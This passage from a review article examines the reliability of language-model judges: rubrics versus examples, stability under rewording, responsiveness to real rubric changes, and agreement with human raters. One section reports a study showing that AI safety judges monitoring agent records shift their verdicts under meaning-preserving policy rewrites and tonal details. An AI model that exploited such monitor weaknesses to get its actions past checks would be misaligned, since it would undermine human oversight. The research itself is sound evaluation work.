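Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, compared a rubric alone with a rubric and scored examples, using a framework called GER-Eval. Its main purpose was to test rubrics that language models write themselves, but the researchers ran the same comparison with human rubrics. Five judges scored chatbot responses (HelpSteer2), news summaries (SummEval), summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed) and replies in conversations (USR). These are the averages over the five judges with human rubrics:

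| Dataset | Agreement between the two prompts | Correlation with people, rubric alone | Correlation with people, rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 78% | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| SummEval | 60% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| SumPubMed | 60% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| USR | 85% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Siro and colleagues treat high agreement between the two prompts as a sign that judges apply rubrics consistently. But examples are supposed to change scores when the judge has misunderstood the rubric, so high agreement may just mean the examples were unnecessary. That seems likely for USR, where the judges already agreed well with people.

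The SummEval result is more worrying because the examples changed about 40% of the scores, if agreement means identical scores, but raised the correlation with human ratings by only 0.03. Many of those changes probably did not correct anything. All the judges ran at temperature zero, but there was no repeat run, so it is unclear how many scores would have changed even without the examples.

With rubrics the models wrote themselves, average agreement between the two prompts was 75% on HelpSteer2 and 63% on SummEval, close to the figures for human rubrics. Examples therefore seem to affect models about as much with their own rubrics as with human ones.

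In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested examples as part of a software framework for rubric-based judging. The software judges each criterion in a separate call and can balance the verdicts in the examples so that they don't bias the judge toward "met" or "unmet". The results of Ahmad and colleagues support balancing the verdicts.

On chemistry exam answers, adding five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 decisions, 54 went from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, so at least a tenth changed for a net gain of 22 correct decisions. Some might also have changed in a rerun without the examples.

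In a second test, the judges applied six criteria to 80 chatbot conversations. Removing the three examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. These changes amount to 3 to 13 of the 480 decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setup only once and warn that the differences include random variation. Llama's agreement with the reference labels was no better than chance, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of examples.

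### Short examples inside a criterion

An example can also be a few words inside the rubric, with no sample text or score. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested this on long reports by AI research tools. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and in one condition each criterion included brief examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy or study.

The paper measured agreement with human experts using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. The examples raised this score by 1.2 to 2.8 points with yes/no verdicts, depending on which tool had written the reports, and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when there was a third verdict for partly satisfied criteria. The paper's text gives a gain of 3–4% for yes/no verdicts, which is more than its table shows for one of the three tools. The figures match those of a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so other judges may respond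 differently.

Having a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifications and examples had a much larger effect, lowering agreement with the experts by 15 to 22 points. *ResearchRubrics* attributes the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. If so, the judge may have applied the new criteria correctly while the experts' verdicts still reflected the old ones. Examples cannot make up for a change in a criterion's meaning. A rewrite meant to clarify a rubric therefore needs the same checks as any new rubric.

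### Rubric or examples

All these comparisons add examples to a rubric. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (Wei, Beckman and colleagues, 2025) instead compares rubrics with examples. GPT-4o-mini marked student answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each prompt contained a model solution and either a rubric written for the question or zero to five examples per label (up to 15 in all).

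Three of the datasets had rubrics. On two sets of university statistics questions, the rubric did better than even the largest set of examples, by about 10% on ISTUDIO and 8% on CLASSIFIES. On ASAP's short answers to school questions, the rubric tied with two examples per label for the worst result.

The rubrics help explain the difference. For a question about whether a student has a good ear for music, the ISTUDIO rubric requires a suitable statistical method and names some that qualify. The ASAP rubric in the paper gives full marks to an answer that "fulfills all the requirements of the task" without listing those requirements, so it gives a judge almost no information beyond what the judge could generate itself.

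Wei and colleagues support this explanation by measuring the text similarity between the rubric and the model solution, which averaged 0.61 for CLASSIFIES and 0.52 for ISTUDIO, but only 0.23 for ASAP. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, especially since they also differ in subject, student age and type of question. But the pattern fits the results of Murugadoss and colleagues, whose rubrics helped most with unusual criteria.

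The researchers also picked the examples at random from the training data. Examples chosen to show the boundary between "correct" and "partially correct" might have done better. The prompt template has room for both a rubric and examples, but the published results don't include a condition that combines them. The results also measure accuracy, not stability under rewording.

### The missing experiment

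No published study appears to cross rubric text, examples and rewordings. The table shows which of the four prompts the closest studies used.

| Study | Bare scale | Rubric | Examples | Both | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, with a model solution | Yes | Yes | No | Accuracy |
| Huynh and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Ranking compared with people; overall compared with separate scores |
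| Siro and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Correlation with people; agreement between the two prompts |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | No | Yes | No | Yes | Accuracy |

Filling the gaps in one study with numbers from another would not work, because the judges, texts and measures all differ.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) removed the three examples in one condition of a test on ASAP essays and replaced the detailed rubric with a generic one in another. Without examples, weighted kappa with human scores fell from 0.663 to 0.503 for one essay question. The test did not include a fourth condition with the generic rubric and no examples, which would have shown whether the effects of the detailed rubric and the examples overlap, at least for agreement with human scores.

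The best example of a fully crossed design is *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026). It tested three judges on psychology assignments with every combination of three rubric conditions (none, condensed or full), three levels of information about typical grades, and three scoring procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error with no rubric, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest error with a condensed one. These are the best of 27 prompts on 153 assignments, so they may partly reflect luck, but they suggest that a full rubric does not always help.

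Corsi and colleagues left out examples partly because the choice of examples can change performance a lot. They also used only one text for each condition, so they could not measure the effect of rewording.

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) calls for systematic work on how prompt wording and examples interact with rubrics. A suitable experiment could use 250 summaries, the four prompts and five wordings of the instruction, with two runs of each combination, for 10,000 calls per judge. People should check that the five wordings require the same judgement, as with the wordings of Subasic and colleagues.

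That version would still depend on one rubric and one set of examples. A larger version could use three paraphrases of the rubric and four sets of examples:

| Prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Bare scale | 1 |
| Rubric | 3 |
| Examples | 4 |
| Both | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Testing these 20 versions with five wordings and two runs takes 50,000 calls per judge, which is affordable for cheap models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested edits to rubric clauses, some with examples attached, and its almost 130,000 calls to five judges cost $237 in total.

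Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, could then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses, which should affect scores, and how much comes from the model, the prompt version or chance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on artificial data, in which three models score 120 student responses with four versions of a rubric and five runs of each, for 7,200 scores. In the larger experiment, the method could show whether a rubric reduces the variation caused by the instruction's wording but adds as much through its own wording.

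Two control conditions would make the results easier to interpret. One would replace the rubric with irrelevant text of the same length, to test whether a longer prompt alone changes the effect of rewording. The other would use examples whose scores contradict the rubric. If the judge followed the rubric under one wording of the instruction and the examples under another, that would show that the wording can determine which standard the judge applies.

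## Whether a stable judge is reading its rubric

A judge that gives every summary a 4 is unaffected by rewording but measures nothing. Something close to this happened in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), where GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to Taiwanese national exams. Six of the questions, mostly essays, had no published rubric. The judges gave nearly all the answers to these questions much the same mark, and these marks also varied least when the same judge regraded the same answer.

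A low rewording cost is good news only if the judge is also responsive, meaning that its verdicts change when the text or the standard really changes:

| Rewording cost | Responsiveness | Example of such a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Its scores follow the text and the written standard |
| Low | Low | It gives every summary a 4 |
| High | High | It tells good summaries from bad ones, but its threshold for a 4 shifts with the phrasing |
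| High | Low | It gives a 5 if the instruction contains the word "excellent" and a 3 otherwise |

Low repeat agreement exposes a judge that answers at random, but nothing in a rewording test exposes one that always answers 4.

Counting changed verdicts is not enough to measure responsiveness, because noise changes verdicts too. Suppose a researcher writes a good and a bad version of each text, and the judge passes or fails each one. Let $R^+$ be the share of pairs in which only the good version passes, and $R^-$ the share in which only the bad one does. Net responsiveness is

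$$R = R^+ - R^-,$$

which equals the pass rate of the good versions minus that of the bad ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0. A judge that tosses a coin gets a quarter of the pairs right by luck, but it gets another quarter exactly wrong, so it also scores 0.

### A small judge that missed most reversals

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying results, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether medical answers from four small models met the criteria clinicians had written for HealthBench. Then they trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88% (guessing scores 50%), depending on which model had written the answers. Rubric text also predicted verdicts better than chance on the research tasks in ResearchRubrics.

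A perfect judge could be just as predictable, so this result doesn't establish that the judge barely needed the answers. Most answers about chest pain advise seeing a doctor, and few give the exact dose of a drug, so a classifier can learn that criteria about exact doses usually aren't met. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the result, and ran two more experiments to test the judge directly.

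In the first, they kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and had another small model, Mistral-7B, write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. This gave them 493 usable pairs.

| Verdicts on the pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Only the answer meant to meet the criterion passes | 37.7% |
| Only the answer meant to violate it passes | 17.8% |
| Both pass | 21.7% |
| Neither passes | 22.7% |

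The judge passed 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so net responsiveness was only about 0.20. Flawed pairs may explain some of this result, since a 7-billion-parameter model can fail to write the requested answer, although Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand. The models also ran at temperature 1.0, and the study reports no repeat runs.

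The second experiment kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. For 82.4% of Gemma answers and 64.7% of Llama answers, the judge found that the answer violated both the criterion and its opposite.

A judge can be right to fail an answer on both versions of a criterion. If "advises seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. Only a plain negation, such as "does not advise seeing a doctor", requires the verdict to reverse. The low rates of change may therefore overstate the problem, but they could also understate it, because the study counted any change as correct, including changes due to noise.

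The published counts are clearer evidence of a problem. An answer that passes one version of a criterion should always fail the opposite version, but answers that passed one version failed the other no more often than answers that failed the first. This judge's verdicts do not seem to have depended on what the criterion required.

It is unclear how far this applies to other judges. Bagaria and colleagues write that the problem is not one of model capacity, but they tested only one small judge from 2024, and a small model also wrote the reversed criteria. Only tests on stronger judges could support that claim.

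### Equivalent safety policies and a more lenient one

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested stability and responsiveness together. Their judges read a record of what an AI agent did, along with a written safety policy, and answered "safe" or "unsafe". The policy plays the role of the rubric. They set three requirements:

- **Equivalent policies.** A rewrite that keeps the policy's meaning should not change the verdict.
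- **Strict and lenient policies.** A more lenient policy should turn "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, in proportion to the change in the standard.
- **Ambiguous cases.** Any remaining instability should fall on cases that people also find unclear.

A judge that ignored the policy would meet the first requirement and fail the second, as Weng and colleagues point out.

Three kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. The first changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The second changed the vocabulary, for example from "must not" to "is prohibited from". The third moved exceptions from their rules into a section at the start. Three annotators compared 500 pairs of policies on six points, such as the scope of the rules and the default verdict. A pair counted as equivalent only if all three annotators agreed on all six points.

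Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times at temperature zero to see how often the verdict changed between identical runs. Their main measure is how often the verdict changed after rewording, minus that baseline rate. All figures in the table are percentages of verdicts.

| Judge | Change between identical runs | Cost: sentence structure | Cost: vocabulary | Cost: exceptions moved | Cost: all three | Change from strict to lenient |
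|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | -0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | -1.5 | -0.8 | -0.8 | 59.0 |

About 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed under the rewrites, compared with about 4% of Claude Haiku's. But nearly 7% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts also changed between identical runs. Rewording itself accounts for changes in 1.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 3.6% of Claude Haiku's. Without the identical runs, GPT-5.4-mini would wrongly appear more sensitive to rewording than Claude Haiku.

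Moving the exceptions did the most damage for three of the four smaller judges. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal unsafe in every run with the original policy but safe once the exceptions came first. Weng and colleagues count this change as a failure because the exception was irrelevant to the case. They are right, but the new verdict looks correct, so a changed verdict is not necessarily worse.

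Gemini's figures exclude many replies that the software could not parse. If every such reply to a rewritten policy counted as a changed verdict, Gemini's overall figure would rise from 7.6% to 26.6%.

### How strongly should the verdicts respond?

When the policy became more lenient, 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five judges went from "unsafe" to "safe". Noise would have produced changes in both directions, so these judges do respond to the policy.

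Weng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones and cannot tell them apart. Their figures don't support this. The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while equivalent rewrites changed at most about 10%. The claim fits smaller changes of meaning better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changed between -2.5% and 6.1% of verdicts beyond the noise, about as many as the equivalent rewrites did. Perhaps few cases were borderline enough for that change to matter.

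A judge can also change its verdicts too often. One of the two benchmarks, ASSEBench, has a strict and a lenient human label for every case, and Weng and colleagues chose their sample so that the two labels differed for half the cases. If the 200 cases in the lenient-policy test kept that balance, human verdicts would change about 50% of the time. By that measure, Claude Haiku and Gemini would change too few verdicts and DeepSeek too many. This comparison is rough because the human labellers may have used different standards from those in the two policies. Comparing the judge's changes with the human ones case by case would be a better test.

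The judges may also have responded to tone. Adding version numbers, audit dates and similar details to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe", although these details contain no rules. A policy full of phrases like "any violation" could similarly lead judges to return more "unsafe" verdicts than its rules justify.

Rewording did not measurably worsen the judgments of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge tested. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear cases under rewrites that kept the meaning. But half the cases in the ASSEBench sample were clear, and three of the five rewrites kept the meaning. If the changes were spread evenly over cases and rewrites, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% would fall in this category. The close match suggests that the judge's noise affects clear and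 unclear cases alike, which is a weakness, but not one caused by wording.

That 31% also accounts for everything GPT-5.6 Sol loses on the Policy Invariance Score, which combines the three requirements into one number. Sol scores 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70. Another flaw is that the score uses only the direction of the strict-to-lenient changes, not how many there were. A judge that changed one verdict in 200, in the right direction, would get full marks for responsiveness. The separate figures for the three requirements are therefore more useful than the combined score.

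The effect of rewording also depends on the policy. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected by rewording of the four smaller judges to the most affected. A team that relies on a safety judge therefore has to test it with the team's own policy.

### Removing a rubric is a weaker test

An older test of whether judges use a rubric is to remove it. When Murugadoss and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate only "quality", without naming a criterion, its average correlation with human scores was still 0.414, compared with 0.469 with the full rubric.

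The averages combine criteria with very different results. For harmlessness, the judges' average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.486 with the general prompt to 0.749 with the name of the criterion and 0.928 with the full rubric. For insightfulness, it fell from 0.444 with the name alone to 0.339 with the full rubric. Murugadoss and colleagues measured only this correlation, so their results don't show how many individual scores changed.

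They also scored texts without a judging prompt, using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity correlated with human ratings of fluency at 0.430, while none of the judging prompts did better than 0.314. Scores can therefore match human ratings fairly well without any rubric, so agreement with people is poor evidence that a judge has followed one.

Lin repeated this kind of test with 2026 models on 12 exam questions, measuring the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer. Removing the official answer as well lowered the correlation to 0.628, raised scores by 7% of full marks, and narrowed the spread of scores across answers. The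 spread did not narrow on a mathematics question that the judges could solve themselves.

This doesn't show that the judges ignored the criteria. If the official answer already implies them, a careful judge can do without them. Testing whether a judge follows the criteria, and not just whether it needs them, requires changing what they mean. Lin's study has no prompts with altered criteria, but it does include a simple check that the judges respond to the answers. Empty answer sheets got zero in all 432 gradings, and official answers got at least 90% of full marks in 285 of 288. Every serious judge should pass this check, so passing it is only weak evidence that a judge can make harder distinctions.

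### Newer judges follow even unreasonable criteria

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, did change the rubric's content, using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 as judges. The judges graded reports on security problems in simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every check in the rubric.

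One rubric had six hand-written checks for each system. Another had twelve checks written by Opus, many of which required things that weren't part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Asgari and colleagues also presented each rubric in three forms. The table shows how many of the 24 correct reports passed with Sonnet as the judge, averaged over two runs.

| Form of the rubric | Hand-written checks | Model-written checks |
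|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Every combination caught all the flawed reports. Changing the judge made little difference. The three models passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written checklist and 0% to 4.2% with the model-written one. These judges applied the checks they were given, even unreasonable ones.

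This is strong evidence that judges respond to their rubrics, and it suggests a different interpretation of the classifier result. Asgari and colleagues note that if the rubric sets how strict the verdicts are, the rubric's text should predict them. A judge could therefore read its rubric closely and still give predictable verdicts.

The evidence is also limited because all the judges are Claude models and the reports are synthetic. The two rubrics demanded very different things, so the test provides little evidence about subtle changes to a rubric. The rubric's form did matter on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people had checked against source texts. The judge passed 41% of the faithful answers when its ten checks were written as a checklist and 75% when the same checks were written as a paragraph. But the paragraph also let the judge forgive one minor failure, so it changed the standard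 as well as the layout.

A judge can also follow most of a rubric but miss one clause. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges a list showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. They told the judges to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judges had to answer "underdetermined", and the prompt explicitly banned majority voting across criteria.

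Six open-weight judges, with reasoning switched off where they had it, handled all 2,855 simple cases correctly but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a judge picked the same response in both orders, it picked the one that won on more criteria, as the banned rule would. Such a judge would look both stable and responsive in a test of only simple cases.

Reasoning almost removed the problem in a similar test, where three judges broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 verdicts on conflicts. But when reasoning judges had to assess real responses themselves, they still named a winner in many conflicts, from 16 of 45 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 25 of 29 for one open-weight judge. They may have scored the responses differently from the human raters and so seen no conflict.

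Another check, similar to Huynh and colleagues' self-agreement, compares a judge's overall verdicts with its own scores on the separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls the share of variation in the verdicts that those scores explain "schematic adherence" and reports values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A low value is a warning that the judge may not be following its rubric, but a high value may only mean that a single general impression shaped every score.

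### What a paired test should contain

A paired test combines changes that must not affect the verdict with changes that must change it. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, trace both kinds of test to CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. The Mill Street bridge summary that ends with the year the bridge opened gets a 4 under the coherence rubric, and a paired test for it could look like this.

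| Change | Example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The identical prompt runs again | 4 |
| Instruction reworded | "How well does the news summary hang together?" | 4 |
| Description reworded | "The sequence is logical apart from one loose connection" | 4 |
| Standard raised | A summary with one weak connection now gets a 3 | 3 |
| Irrelevant level changed | The description of a 1 now also covers empty summaries | 4 |
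| Text damaged | The three sentences appear in reverse order | Below 4 |
| Text repaired | The last sentence now explains where buses will go during repairs | 5 |

Making an irrelevant level of the rubric sound stricter helps show whether a judge is reading the rubric or reacting to its tone. A judge that reacts to tone would lower the score even though the changed level doesn't apply.

A test's expected result has to fit the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao note that added detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. They check whether each test fits the criterion, whether the edited text really contains the intended change, and whether the expected result follows for that text. A panel of GPT-5.2 judges found that only 57% of their automatically generated candidate tests met all three conditions. Without these checks, many apparent failures would come from flawed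 tests.

When a change should alter the verdict, the test also needs a strict pass criterion. In one of Ludwick and Hsiao's tests, the software adds an insulting sentence to a neutral text, and the judge passes if the toxicity score does not fall. A judge that gives every text the same score therefore passes. Requiring the score to rise would catch this judge, as long as the original text is not already at the top of the scale.

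A judge can be worse at recognizing violations of a rubric than compliance with it, or the reverse, so it helps to test both. The *Judge Reliability Harness* edited 16 records of AI agents to break the rubric and 16 to meet it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of the improved records correctly but only 11 of the damaged ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the damaged records, judging 14 correctly compared with 12 of the improved ones. Samples this small can reveal a serious weakness but can't rank judges reliably.

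Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges on their SANE tests of faithfulness to a source text, then compared that ranking with how well the judges matched human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852, compared with 0.100 for tests from the *Judge Reliability Harness*. One possible reason for the gap is that most of the harness's basic tests use changes that should not affect the score, and a judge can pass those without reading closely. The harness's ranking is also less precise because it supplied only 55 valid cases, compared with 165 for SANE.

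A paired test should include some texts close to the boundary between two labels, because a flawless summary would score 5 out of 5 under most versions of the rubric. The results should list repeat agreement, the effect of rewording and net responsiveness separately. On a scale from 1 to 5, net responsiveness is the share of texts whose scores move in the expected direction minus the share whose scores move the other way. It counts only rubric changes that should move the score.

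## Whether consistent verdicts are correct verdicts

A judge can respond to every change in its rubric and still apply a different standard from the people it replaces. Researchers measure four kinds of agreement: a judge's agreement with itself when the same prompt runs again, with itself when the wording changes, with other judges, and with people. They may call a judge "reliable" based on any one of these, although each can change while the others stay the same.

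### Four kinds of agreement

In this invented example, an editor clarifies a rubric, and judges A and B score four summaries before and after the edit. Each judge always gives the same scores when a prompt is repeated.

| Summary | People | A before | A before, reworded | B before | A after | A after, reworded | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
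| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After the edit, judge A gives the same verdict across wordings on four summaries instead of two, and the two judges agree with each other on four instead of none. But each judge still matches the human verdicts on two summaries. The edit only moved judge B to judge A's interpretation of the rubric.

Real judges show similar gaps. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, using a rubric with anchors for five score ranges. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340. The human raters agreed almost perfectly, so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlations. Newer, larger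 judges would probably do better, but the score anchors did not make these two accurate.

High repeat agreement is common among both good and bad judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, 16 of them for consistency. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.977. But on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Qwen's kappa with the correct labels was 0.289 and Gemini's was 0.841. Qwen also tended to favour answers in one position, a bias that repeats from run to run.

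Different judges can share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't establish that their verdicts are correct. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
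|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which has requirements that a rater can check.

The comparison has to be between single raters. When Mukherjee and colleagues instead compared each judge with the average of the three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. That would make judges look better than people (0.474), but only because an average contains less noise than one person's ratings.

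### Editing the clauses on which judges disagree

If judges disagree about a clause in a rubric, the clause may be unclear, and clarifying it might make the judges agree more with one another and with people. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The texts they judged came from SummEval, HealthBench and USR, a set of conversational replies.

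An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, first split the SummEval and USR rubrics into clauses. Han and Kim added the 34 official HealthBench criteria unchanged, for a total of 75 clauses. The judges gave a separate verdict on each clause for a development sample, and the clauses they disagreed on most counted as contested. The editor then rewrote 23 contested clauses after seeing the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons, but no human scores.

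The judges scored a separate set of texts under six conditions, for a total of 129,770 requests including repeat runs on some of the texts:

- the original rubric
- a published judging prompt for the same task
- a single rewrite of the whole rubric, made without information about disagreement
- the original rubric as a list of clauses
- the list with the contested clauses edited
- the list with the same number of randomly chosen other clauses edited

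The last condition matters most, because almost any edit might raise agreement. The table shows the effect of editing the contested clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges, while Kendall's tau (SummEval), macro F1 (HealthBench) and a rank correlation (USR) measure agreement with people.

| Benchmark | Among judges, compared with the original | Among judges, compared with random edits | With people, compared with the original |
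|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | -0.007 (-0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | -0.012 (-0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (-0.017 to 0.023) | -0.023 (-0.043 to -0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (-0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (-0.011 to 0.023) |

Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the change on SummEval met this standard. Agreement with the SummEval experts hardly changed, and judging by the interval, a gain of more than about 0.02 is unlikely. The drop on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the nine planned tests.

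Their explanation is the one in the invented table. An unclear clause has several readings, and an editor without human scores can't know which one the annotators used, so its edit may lead all the judges to the wrong one. On all three benchmarks, the judges agreed with people slightly less after edits to contested clauses than after random edits, although the interval for each difference includes zero. The editor also belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, which could make those three more likely to read its phrasing the same way.

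Besides clarifying the wording, the editor added up to two pairs of passing and failing texts as examples when the judges had agreed unanimously on suitable ones. Twelve of the 23 contested clauses and 16 of the 23 random ones got examples, but none of the contested HealthBench clauses did. The random edits included examples more often but barely raised agreement, so examples alone probably don't explain the SummEval result. But examples may help more when a clause is contested, and the published totals don't show how many of the six contested SummEval clauses had them. Examples could also affect agreement with people, as they may have done for GPT-4o on Huynh and colleagues' essays. Testing the edited clauses with and without their examples would separate the effect of the examples from that of the wording.

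On SummEval, the edits raised repeat agreement from 75.4% to 78.6% for GPT-6 Luna and from 89.8% to 94.9% for Gemini, but lowered it from 91.4% to 88.7% for Opus and from 93.8% to 90.8% for Sonnet. Agreement between the judges rose even though repeat agreement fell for two of them.

The closest this experiment comes to a rewording test is its single rewrite of the whole rubric, which changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every benchmark. Individual verdicts may still have changed, as they did in *Prompt Lottery*, where rewording did not change the ranking of four models on one task even though agreement between verdicts was low.

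Two judges can agree on an obvious error, as happened in one case from the preliminary checks. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Haiku and Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of a follow-up question. Haiku's explanation was correct that such a response should fail, but Haiku still gave the verdict "met".

### Separating the text from the prompt

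Choi, Park and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Their graded response model assumes that each text has a hidden quality $\theta$, which stays the same however the prompt is worded. Each version of the prompt has its own thresholds $b_k$ between scores and its own sharpness $a$. The probability of a score of at least $k$ is

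$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}.$$

This resembles the earlier model of an impression and thresholds, except that a text near a threshold can fall on either side. If $a = 2$, the quality is 1, and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the text gets at least a 4 with probability 0.73. A rewording that raises the threshold to 1 lowers that probability to 0.50 without changing the quality.

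The first phase tests consistency under the typos, line breaks and synonyms mentioned earlier, each in its own version of the prompt. The synonym version replaces five words, such as "evaluate" with "assess". The researchers used two measures:

- **Prompt consistency.** For each version, they calculated how much estimated quality varied among texts with the same score. The measure is the standard deviation of this figure across versions, divided by its mean. A value of at most 0.10 passes.
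- **Marginal reliability.** This is the share of the variation in estimated quality that does not come from estimation error. A value of at least 0.70 passes.

Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored summaries, chat responses and images. Only 15 of the 98 judge-criterion combinations for text passed both tests, and none of the image combinations did. GPT-4o passed on three of the four SummEval criteria but failed on coherence.

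The first phase also tested whether longer criteria protect against rewording. The short prompt for conversational replies gave each quality a one-line definition, while the detailed prompt explained what to look for and what should lower a score. The detailed prompt improved prompt consistency in 25 of 35 combinations, and its average fell from about 0.22 to 0.16 (lower is more consistent). Asking for reasoning as well made little difference overall. Choi and colleagues write that it helped further, but their published values average about 0.17 with reasoning.

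This is some of the most direct evidence that fuller criteria help, but it is not strong. Five synonyms change a smaller share of a long prompt than of a short one, so the test was milder for the detailed prompt. The study included no repeat run to measure noise. The measure also compares the spread of quality within scores, not the verdicts, so two wordings could produce different verdicts on many texts and still look consistent. The printed prompts also contain contradictions, such as the SummEval prompt asking for scores from 1 to 3 in one place and from 1 to 5 in another.

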